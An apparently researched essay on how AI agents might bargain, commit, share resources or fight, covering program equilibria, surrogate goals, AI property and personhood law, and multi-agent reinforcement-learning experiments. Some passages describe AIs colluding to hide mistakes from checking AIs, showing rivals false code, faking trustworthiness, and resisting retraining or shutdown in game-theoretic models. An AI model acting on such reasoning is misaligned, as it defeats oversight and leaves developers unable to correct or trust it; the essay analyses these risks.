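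In an online discussion about conflict between advanced AIs, one participant claimed that sufficiently rational agents "will never go to war". Because war wastes resources, the participant argued, they would work out who would probably win and divide the resources accordingly. They could even fight a simulated war and accept the result as binding. Another participant replied that this assumed AIs would not face the two obstacles Fearon had identified, which are the inability to make binding commitments and reasons to keep secrets. Researchers have since studied several methods that might remove these obstacles, or at least make a failed negotiation less harmful.

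### Promises written in code

Suppose two programmers must each decide, once, whether to open their disk space to public use. If both share, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one shares, that programmer loses 1 and the other gains 3. Each does one point better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and get nothing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to share doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

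In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a program instead of a move, and let the programs read each other. Both players can submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise withholds. The texts then match, so both programs share and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program withholds, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither gains by switching, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

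This deals with the commitment problem, because each side can see what the other will do instead of having to trust it. In the earlier two-year example, B attacked because it could not rely on A to accept a small share once A was strong. A program that divided both years' prizes would remove B's reason to attack, but only if A could not replace the program in the second year. B could not tell from the program's code how long A would keep using it.

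Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, because a program with one extra blank line would fail the match even if it behaved identically. The three researchers study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. If each program simply ran the other, neither would ever finish. One solution is for each program to share at random 5% of the time and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs always share, after about twenty nested runs on average.

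A program can also look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines one that cooperates only if it finds such a proof below a set length. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof even though each one's choice depends on the other's. No opponent can exploit such a program, because it never cooperates with one that is going to defect.

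### Showing strength without showing weakness

Even a perfectly reliable promise is of limited use if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If countries can prove their strength, strong ones usually will, so an opponent will take silence as a sign of weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where this fails. Inspectors who assess a country's army would also learn where its weak point is, and their government could use this for a sneak attack.

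Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. A has an 80% chance of beating B if B is weak and a 40% chance if B is strong, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak. As in the earlier case where A did not know how much a war would hurt B, A does best on average by making a demand that B may refuse. It asks for 85, which B would accept only if weak, instead of 45, which B would accept whether weak or strong. A therefore runs a 20% risk of war.

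A strong B can expect 50 from that war. If it let inspectors in, the two sides might settle on 40 for A and 60 for B, which would leave each 10 better off than fighting. But if A then attacked the weak point and did damage worth 20, B would be left with 40, so B does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses information only to certain other programs. B's program could reveal everything to a program that would accept the 60–40 split and not exploit the weak point, and reveal nothing to any other. They prove that agents with such programs can reach any efficient outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure against opponents determined to punish it. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would benefit one side without harming another.

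Software may also have an advantage over a human inspector, who cannot forget the plan of a fortress. An inspecting program could run on B's own computers and report a single number, and B could then delete the program. Di Giovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what extremely transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems don't have these abilities. They also assume that agents can withhold information but cannot fake it.

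### One agent with two owners

The participant who thought that rational agents would never fight expected them to merge into a single AI with a combined goal. Once two agents had handed over all their resources to it, neither would be left to break the agreement. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a shared agent that gives each owner's goal a fixed weight can leave both owners worse off if they have different beliefs.

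In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits it equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both therefore prefer the second arrangement, although neither cares what colour the cake is.

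Critch and Russell proved that an efficient shared agent always settles bets of this kind to some degree. At each step it maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

where w is an owner's starting weight, P is the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, and E is the benefit that the owner would expect from the action. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's interests now count nine times as much as Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

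A simulated war could help two sides that disagree about their odds in a real one. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning a prize of 100 at 80%, B put A's chance at 50%, and no fixed division satisfied both. If they let the simulation decide who gets everything, A expects 80 and B expects 50, each 10 more than from a real war. They have to agree that the simulation has the same odds as the real war, but not on what those odds are.

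Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the owners, including the loser, remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled. Two countries that shared an AI could back out, although two AIs that had merged completely could not. The owners must also agree on the starting weights, and two AIs that would have fought over how to divide a power grid might fight over the weights instead.

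Critch's main motive for the research was to prevent an arms race. If two countries can't agree on what a shared AI should do, each may rush to build its own, with less time to make it safe. An agent that lets each side bet on its own beliefs makes sharing more attractive to both.

### Threats that do less harm

Some proposals try to limit the damage when negotiations fail. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves a local market. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes her money and he loses customers.

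Bob could prepare for this by giving his agent a *surrogate goal*, making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. She could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she is no worse off than if she had bought the adverts, and Bob loses nothing. To give her a reason to switch, he could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat of adverts. But the plan works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about burnt money.

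Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old by current standards. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Instructions in a prompt worked badly. Splitting the task into three separate steps worked much better. The model detected the threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. Further training on examples worked about as well, but it also changed the models' behaviour by about 9 percentage points in situations where money might burn and nobody was making a threat, compared with at most 5 points for the three-step method.

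Surrogate goals are a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player does at least as well as in the original, however they would have played it. Such changes are valuable because agents that can make binding agreements must still choose which one to make. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can enforce any outcome that gives each player at least what the others cannot prevent it from getting. Programs could therefore enforce an equal split or a 70–30 split, and each side may expect to get the one it prefers.

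*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. In this version, Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it never concedes. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff from any other outcome, so both could gain if they agreed that Player 2 would concede and that they would share the payoff.

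They therefore agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to let the papers determine what they actually do. If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 concedes and receives 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they really crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. The payoffs to Players 1 and 2 are:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Original game | Game on paper |
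|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so no payoff is lower than before. The differences between payoffs have all halved, so the players have no reason to play differently. In both games, for example, daring is worthwhile if the chance that the other player dares is less than one in six. Each can therefore accept the new game while still expecting the other to back down. The method does not settle the dispute, and the players still crash in five of every twelve cases where they would have crashed before.

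### Is this the code that runs?

All these devices require each side to know what the other will actually do. An AI could show a rival a peaceful program and then run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can switch programs undetected, pairs of programs can sustain only the outcomes that players could sustain in the original game. In the disk-space example, both programmers would go back to withholding.

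Even a genuine copy of a program may behave well on every test its opponent thinks of and badly elsewhere, so testing works only if the program can't tell a test from the real thing. An AI could run on a computer that both sides trust, but it might keep other copies offline. Showing its code to a rival could also reveal flaws that the rival could exploit. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes superintelligent agents that put much of their effort into changing their own goals so that others will think, "falsely or not", that they are trustworthy.

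Partial knowledge of an opponent can still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight short programs that received only uncertain information about which opponent they faced. More information allowed more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. It also led to more cooperation when programs that scored well became more common.

Present-day AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. They consist largely of billions of numbers, and even someone with a complete and genuine copy can't easily tell what the system will do in a crisis. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can understand ordinary code that plays on someone's behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for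 ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is high for a decision about whether to disarm.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Before each new round, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive when it helped and some only to maximise their score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. But in simulated evolution, a population of deceivers was as stable as a population of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents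 that only maximised their score displaced both deceivers and cooperators. Agents were able to cooperate when they could read each other's code, but cooperation was not the usual result.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to get an approximate reading of what other agents will do. Exact proofs may also become easier to get. Duclaux and colleagues report that AI agents wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof in about two months. Yet even among their eight short programs, the results of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

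### The race to commit first

Even two AIs that could verify each other's code perfectly and had no secrets could commit to incompatible demands, like the earlier pair of agents that each committed to taking 70 units out of 100. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, makes both assumptions and describes how bargaining could still fail. Alice might lock in a demand for 50% of a resource while Bob locks in a demand for 70%. Each then does whatever it committed to do if the talks failed, which may mean fighting.

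Two agents that have never met may have no good reason to expect the same settlement. If Alice submits a program that enforces an equal split and Bob submits one that enforces 70–30, each program detects the mismatch and punishes the other. Most work on program equilibrium avoids this outcome by assuming an equilibrium, in which each side's program is the best reply to the other's, but the post does not make that assumption.

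Being first can also be an advantage. Suppose that Alice and Bob are equally strong, the resource is worth 100, and fighting would leave each with 40 on average. If neither commits early, they split it equally. If only Bob commits early, he can demand 59, and Alice will accept 41 because it is slightly better than fighting. If both demand 59, they fight. Let q be the probability that Alice commits early, and suppose Bob must decide without knowing whether she has. Committing is better for him if

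59(1 − q) + 40q > 50(1 − q) + 41q

which is true whenever q is below 0.9. He should therefore commit unless he is more than 90% sure that she is doing the same. If each is exactly 90% likely to commit, neither can gain by changing, and 81% of these disputes end in a fight.

A conditional program could avoid some of these fights. In the post's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. She then wouldn't have to surrender if Bob committed first, or hold to one rigid demand. But she may not yet be able to write such a program, or to prove that she will follow it. A blunt demand needs less technology, so Bob could make one while she is still working on her program.

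Alice might refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, since an early demand is less useful to him if it can't influence her. This is risky because Bob might do the same, and each would then commit without knowing what the other had done. The post suggests that agents could instead make partial commitments early, such as handing future negotiations to a successor with a surrogate goal, and settle the details when they have better tools.

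Agents could also prepare for incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate, replacing a wasteful clash with an outcome better for both. A reader of the bargaining post suggested milder punishments. If both sides demand 51% and each destroys a little of the other's share in proportion to the shortfall, both end up with 47%. Together they lose 6% of the resource, much less than a war might destroy. But Alice and Bob would have to adopt either method before one of them made a commitment that ruled it out.

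Even highly rational agents could fight, because committing early may be the rational choice for each agent even though it makes a fight likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares advanced AIs that solve human problems of cooperation to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

### People outside the deal

People could not use most of these devices when dealing with machines. A government has no source code to show, and it can't prove what its successor will do after the next election. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people and an AGI that understand each other's incentives. If the AGI would do at least as well by confronting people as by cooperating, then in the only equilibrium people try to shut it down and it fights back. Two AIs in the same position might avoid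 the fight by exchanging programs, but people could offer the AGI only the kinds of promises they already make to one another.

An agreement between AIs can also be efficient for them and terrible for everyone else. Suppose two AIs settle a dispute over a river by each taking half the water. Neither could get more without the other getting less, so the agreement counts as efficient, but the town downstream has no water. A safe Pareto improvement has the same limitation, because it protects only the players whose payoffs are in the payoff table.

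Some agreements between AI systems would be against people's interests. Developers often use one AI to check another's work, and the check fails if the two agree to hide mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the bad outcome. They cite reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Their simulations suggest that developers could make collusion harder by limiting what AI systems know about each other. But the same limits would make it harder for the systems to verify each other's promises, which they would need to do to settle a dispute without fighting.

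## What property is for, and whether software would have any

If two AIs settle a dispute over a river by taking half the water each, the settlement lasts only while each leaves the other's half alone, so each has something very like property. Whether software would have property as people do depends on what property is for, and there are two different accounts of that.

### Wedding rings and rowing boats

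The first account bases property on the owner's body and feelings. The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that people have a right to food and drink because they have a right to stay alive. He also argued that they own their bodies and their labour, so a man who gathers acorns owns the acorns. Two centuries later, the psychologist William James counted a man's clothes, house and bank account as parts of his self. In 1982 the legal scholar Margaret Radin argued that insurance money can make up for the loss of a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but not one stolen from the person who wears it.

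If property came only from needs and attachments like these, software that had neither would have no property. The fourth line of the argument for peaceful AI relies on this account.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the second account in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noted that goods are scarce, that people are generous mainly to their friends and relations, and that anyone who takes another person's goods can use them as well as the owner could. Each person is therefore safer leaving other people's things alone, as long as the others do the same. They need no formal agreement to do this, just as two men in Hume's example row a boat in time without having promised to.

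Hume thought people let one another keep what they already have partly because they hate to part with familiar things. But this attachment only helps explain why they choose that rule. They need some rule because quarrelling over every object would leave them all worse off, and this reason might apply to software too.

### A prize worth 4 and a fight that costs 10

The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that such a rule can survive even among animals that don't understand it. In his *hawk-dove game*, two animals meet over a prize worth 4. A hawk always fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser suffers an injury that costs it 10. On average, each hawk therefore gets (4 − 10)/2, or −3. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

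| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Among doves, a hawk does better than its neighbours, and among hawks, a dove does. If h is the share of hawks in the population, the two do equally well when

−3h + 4(1 − h) = 2(1 − h)

which gives h = 0.4. So 40% of contestants will fight for the prize, and since a fight takes two hawks, 16% of meetings end in one. The average gain is 1.2. If nobody fought it would be 2, so injuries cost each contestant 0.8 per meeting.

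Suppose that every animal follows the rule "the holder keeps it". Each is ready to fight if it reached the prize first and gives way if it came second, so no fights occur. Because each animal is the holder about half the time, the average gain rises to 2. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because an animal that breaks it does worse. A newcomer that attacks gets −3 on average instead of 0, and a holder that gives way loses a prize it could have kept.

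The opposite rule, "the newcomer takes it", would in theory prevent fights equally well, although things would change hands constantly. To avoid a fight, both animals must be able to see which of them is the newcomer, and they must follow the same rule. In this sense property is a convention, like driving on the left.

The rule fails if the prize is worth more than the harm from fighting. If the prize is worth 12 and the harm is 10, a newcomer that attacks can expect (12 − 10)/2, or 1, which is better than walking away with nothing. Everybody then fights and gains 1 on average, although sharing would have given them 6 each. Hume saw something similar in human emergencies. He thought nobody would blame shipwreck survivors for grabbing whatever might save them, whoever had owned it before.

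It can also fail if the newcomer is much stronger. With the original prize of 4, a newcomer that wins with probability w gains by attacking if

4w − 10(1 − w) > 0

which is true when w is above 5/7, or about 71%. Hume drew a harsh conclusion from this kind of inequality. If people lived among rational creatures too weak to resist them, he wrote in 1751, kindness would oblige people to treat those creatures gently, but the creatures could not own anything. He was imagining people as the stronger side.

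The game doesn't require players with bodies. The prize could be four minutes on a fast processor, and the loss could be ten minutes of work destroyed when two programs overwrite each other's files. Programmers already prevent such clashes with *locks*. A program takes a lock on a file before changing it, and other programs wait until it has finished. This is a very short-lived version of "the holder keeps it", though the operating system often forces the other programs to wait.

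Software might also break the rule more readily. If good backups reduced the harm from a clash from 10 to 3, a prize of 4 would be worth fighting for, and a newcomer would have no reason to defer to the holder.

### Passwords, quotas and other belongings

An AI agent has no use for a coat, but it could hold a computing quota, a bank account, a password or a collection of data. Some of these need an owner more than others. Only one agent can spend a given dollar or use a given hour of processor time, so two agents with different goals can compete for either. But both can read the same file without leaving less of it for the other, so an agent would need to keep others away from data only if the data had to stay accurate or secret, as a customer list might.

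An agent that finds the password to a company's account possesses the money, but the money is not its property. Most of what agents now hold is a kind of loan. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, describe such agents as assets of an owner who decides what they can use, supplies their energy and can retire them. They contrast these with agents designed to survive, which would have their own resources and compete with people for more. They expect the second kind to remain rare because it would be risky and not very useful.

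An agent may need to exclude others from things it doesn't own. A receptionist doesn't own the appointment book, yet she can't do her job if strangers write in it. An agent that books operations for a hospital has the same need, and the hospital owns whatever the agent keeps others from using.

### Who owns it after the copy?

Suppose an agent earns $1,000 and then makes a copy of itself. Both remember earning the money and know the password. If both run on new machines, it may not be clear which is the original.

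One way to divide resources among software agents is to give each an equal share, but that rewards copying. If two agents share ten units of computing power, each gets five. If one then makes eight copies of itself, there are ten agents, and it and its copies get nine of the units. Treating all the copies as one owner removes this reward. This works well while the copies have the same goals, but after a month of working for different clients, one copy might spend money that another had promised to a supplier.

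Salib and Goldstein (2026) leave the question open in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. That description fits the copies that were searching for the same cure, but not the two assistants that wanted the same hour with a surgeon. Yang and Zhai raise a similar puzzle about whether a group of identical drones with one central controller counts as one agent or several.

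The answer would matter a great deal if AIs had strong rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own the computing power it needs to exist and its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. No one could take these rights away. The paper leaves the question of how to count agents that can multiply for later discussion. If each copy had these rights in full, an AI could create a new, permanent claim on the world's computers by copying itself.

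Pausing an agent causes a milder problem. A sleeping woman still owns her car, and everybody expects her to wake up and want it. A paused program could be idle for ten years, and other agents might not know whether anybody would ever restart it. Programmers often put a time limit on a lock so that a crashed program can't block a file forever. An agent's claims could lapse in the same way unless somebody renewed them.

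Merging is probably the easiest case, because companies often do it. The new company takes over the assets and debts of the old ones, and if it later splits, a document sets out who gets what. The legal owner is an entry in a register, which stays the same even if every employee is replaced. Agents could own property in the same way, through a registered account that would remain the owner even if none of the programs using it lasted a week.

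### A mind without a self

The strongest philosophical reason to doubt that an AI would own things is that it might not think of itself as a separate being. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Shanahan (2012) argued that a sharp division between an inner self and an outer world is built into human minds because they evolved to keep one organism and its offspring alive. The division makes people fear their own extinction and leads philosophers to questions they never settle, such as whether a person would survive having her mind uploaded to a computer.

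An AI without this biological inheritance might escape it. The philosopher John Campbell imagined intelligent creatures that often split like amoebas and often merge, each inheriting the memories of those it came from. He thought that such creatures could have no notion of a self. Shanahan adapted the thought experiment by slowing the splitting and merging, so that each creature would last long enough to finish a train of thought. He expected these creatures to conclude only that "there is thought", where Descartes concluded "I think". Shanahan pointed out that a society of them would be easier to create in software, where memories are simpler to copy and join.

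Shanahan saw no reason to expect such an AI to want to reproduce or modify itself. He did not predict that anyone would build one, and he acknowledged that other powerful and destructive AIs might never reach this state.

If he is right, the first account of property would not apply to these minds. A creature that expects to merge with its neighbour has little reason to hoard, and it could not be attached to anything the way a person is attached to a wedding ring. But suppose one of them has spent eighteen hours simulating a protein when another starts a different job on the same machine and overwrites its memory. The simulation is ruined, even if neither creature has a self. To prevent this, they need only mark the machine as busy and agree to leave busy machines alone. The rule in the hawk-dove game refers only to a holder and a newcomer, so it can apply to two jobs even if no selves are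 involved.

Shanahan said in a footnote that he was discussing only a metaphysical idea of the self, not the practical ability to tell self from other. A mind could therefore lack that idea and still know which of two jobs it was running. It would probably give up what it owned more graciously than most people, and hand over the machine without regret when another job needed it more.

### When nobody needs to own anything

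Property is only one way to avoid clashes over scarce things. In a large data centre, one program usually assigns machines to jobs and takes them back when the jobs end. The jobs don't own the machines or bargain with one another. Similarly, a manager in an office can move a printer between desks without buying it.

A shared goal makes this kind of allocation much easier. Suppose a scheduler has ten units of computing power and asks two agents how much they need. If both are trying to find the same cure, they have no reason to lie. If each wants only its own project to succeed, both may ask for eight when five would do, and the scheduler can't tell how much each one needs. Charging them for each unit would discourage exaggeration, but only if they had their own budgets, which would be something like property.

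Hume thought that property would be pointless if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves. He gave the example of a happily married couple who stop distinguishing between mine and yours. Such a couple may still lock the front door to keep outsiders from taking their things, and monks who have given up all personal possessions may live in a monastery that owns farms. A shared goal or a central allocator removes the need for property only among those who share the goal or accept the allocator's decisions.

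### What the law allows in 2026

Under current American law, AI systems are the property of whoever creates them. According to Salib and Goldstein, an owner may copy, change, restrict or delete a system at will and keep anything it earns, and the system can't make an enforceable contract.

Only a legal person can own property. Human beings, companies and towns are all legal persons, but several US states have passed laws to deny AI that status. Idaho's 2022 statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and leaves the status of companies unchanged. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to the law firm Orrick, a Tennessee law that excludes AI from the definition of "person" took effect in April 2026.

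Ohio's bill is more explicit about property. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including land, patents, bank accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for the AI. AI systems also could not marry, serve as company directors or be liable for harm. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. The bill was still in committee in April 2026 and is not law.

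Other bills have stalled. The Missouri House considered one with a nearly identical property clause, but it died when the session ended, according to the legislation tracker Ungovr. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after April.

The Ohio sponsor, Thad Claggett, is mainly worried about who pays when things go wrong. He told News From The States that courts should find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". But some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI itself as well as the company that made it, Kaste (2026) reported for NPR in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*. A court can't collect damages from a defendant that owns nothing, so holding an AI liable would probably mean letting it have some money or requiring somebody to insure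 it.

Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, an organisation, objects to how permanent these laws are. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), he counted at least nine states that had introduced or passed one, and found none with an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He also reported that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging Utah's law in court.

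Even a permanent ban would affect only property, not control. A legislature can declare that an agent controls nothing, but an agent with the only copy of a password still controls whatever the password opens.

### A stake in peace

Law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, whose work on war between people and AI is discussed above, think that treating capable AIs purely as property makes war more likely. Suppose a company's AI has goals that overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company has good reason to delete or retrain the old system. The AI has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once they are erased. The police and the courts would side with the company.

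Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

They argue that several obvious remedies would fail. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little when it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down requires people to give something up without getting anything they can rely on in return, so the AI would expect them to go back on it. A contract not to fight would also fail, because the winner of a war would leave the loser no court to sue in.

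They propose instead that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then sell a vaccine design in return for computing time to use as it likes, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. The right to property is essential to the plan, because an AI gains nothing from a sale if its owner can take the proceeds. Companies already have all these rights, although they aren't human and their goals often differ from everybody else's.

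In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade then becomes the best strategy for both. They suggest this may also be why countries whose economies depend on one another are less likely to fight.

The payoffs are only illustrative, but the conclusion depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth

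3/0.001 = 3,000

and no number of them will ever add up to 5,000. The discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade. A small chance after each trade that the other side will stop dealing has the same effect. For trade to keep the peace, its future value has to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

Trade also doesn't make attacking irrational in every case. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose that peaceful trade would be worth 6,000 to each side in total, and let q be the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is better than attacking if

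6,000q > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

which is true only when q is above one half. At 10,000, one chance in six would be enough. So the rights would turn a situation in which both sides should attack into one in which they need some trust. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could help with this as well, by giving everyone an obvious peaceful arrangement to expect, much like Schelling's focal points.

The earlier analysis of commitment problems raises a more serious objection. Every contract that pays an AI in computing power makes it a little stronger, so lawful trade could give people the same reason to attack early as in the two-year example. The AI would also have less interest in trade if people had less to offer it. Salib and Goldstein think that people could remain useful trading partners for a long time, even after AI surpasses them at every task. But they limit their argument to AIs of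 moderate power and accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen. They regard property and contract rights as a foundation on which lawmakers could build further duties for AIs. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when the First World War began, so extensive trade does not guarantee peace.

Some experts fear that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety, and that a fair procedure could allow people to switch off an AI that had rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a human prisoner, can be offline for a while without permanent harm. Both replies are reasonable as law but less helpful in an emergency, when people may need to stop a system before any hearing could begin. The AI might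 also still resist a shutdown it expected to be permanent.

It is also unclear why a company would build an AI that could keep its own earnings. This question came up when Salib discussed the proposal in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). A developer might recover its costs by taking a share of the AI's earnings, but if it could set that share at 99%, the AI would have very little to lose by fighting.

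## What happens when AI agents share scarce resources

The hawk-dove game predicts that two agents will leave each other's things alone if they would lose more by fighting than they would gain from the prize. To see how real AI systems behave, researchers put several of them in a small artificial world without enough resources for all of them and record what they do. The early experiments used simple agents that learned only from reward. Later ones used language models, which had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. If the simple agents fight over food, they can't be imitating people, as language models might be, because they have never processed any text.

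### Two agents and a few apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a study from Google's AI lab DeepMind, put two agents in a game called Gathering. Each agent moved around a grid and earned one point for every apple it picked up. Apples grew back after a fixed delay. An agent could also fire a beam that removed its rival from the game for a set time after two hits, but hitting a rival earned no points. The agents began by moving at random, and a learning algorithm gradually made them favour actions that led to more points.

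After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at rivals often where apples were scarce and less often where they were plentiful. They also fired more if a hit removed the rival for longer, which gave the shooter more time alone with the apples. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, shooting was pointless, and even patient agents did not learn to do it.

Patience otherwise made the agents more aggressive, because shooting takes time and brings in extra apples only later. At the usual setting, each step of delay reduced the value of a point by 1%, so an apple 25 steps away was worth 78% of an immediate one. At 10% per step, the same apple would be worth only 7%, and shooting would rarely be worthwhile. Patience favoured peace in Salib and Goldstein's model of trade, but in Gathering the delayed benefit came from removing a rival.

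Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased one prey, and both earned points if both were near when one caught it. Larger networks led to more cooperation in this game. Leibo and his co-authors explain that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in the first, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. This counts against Clarke's proposed law that more intelligence brings more cooperation, but it fits Pinker's view that intelligence serves whatever goal it is given.

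Gathering shows that rivalry can produce aggression in agents with no bodies, no ancestors and no human text to imitate. It doesn't show that they would choose fighting over a deal, because the researchers gave them a beam but no way to talk, trade or agree to take turns.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), another DeepMind team, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, made apples grow back faster where more apples were nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples were nearby, but only 1% if there were one or two. If there were none, nothing grew there again until the next round. An agent on its own learned to leave enough apples for the orchard to recover.

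Twelve AI agents gathering apples in a shared orchard did not fight at first. For about 900 rounds they got better at finding apples and stopped firing their beams at rivals, which seemed to bring no benefit. Then they became so efficient that they stripped the orchard halfway through each round. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 rounds they learned that hitting a rival left more apples for the shooter. Fighting spread, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

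The harvest recovered because each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, which left fewer agents picking at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard. Fighting therefore limited picking, as a quota limits fishing, though not very well. In a later test, the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents never fired. But each agent did better by firing, whatever the others did, so the only stable outcome was for all of them to fire.

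The agents also learned to hold territory. When only one of the twelve had a beam, it took over part of the orchard, kept the others out and let its apples grow back. It collected more than the rest, which stripped the remaining land. The researchers then gave every agent a beam and built maps with walled areas, each with a single entrance. Inequality rose because the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the apples for a long time. If one area was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

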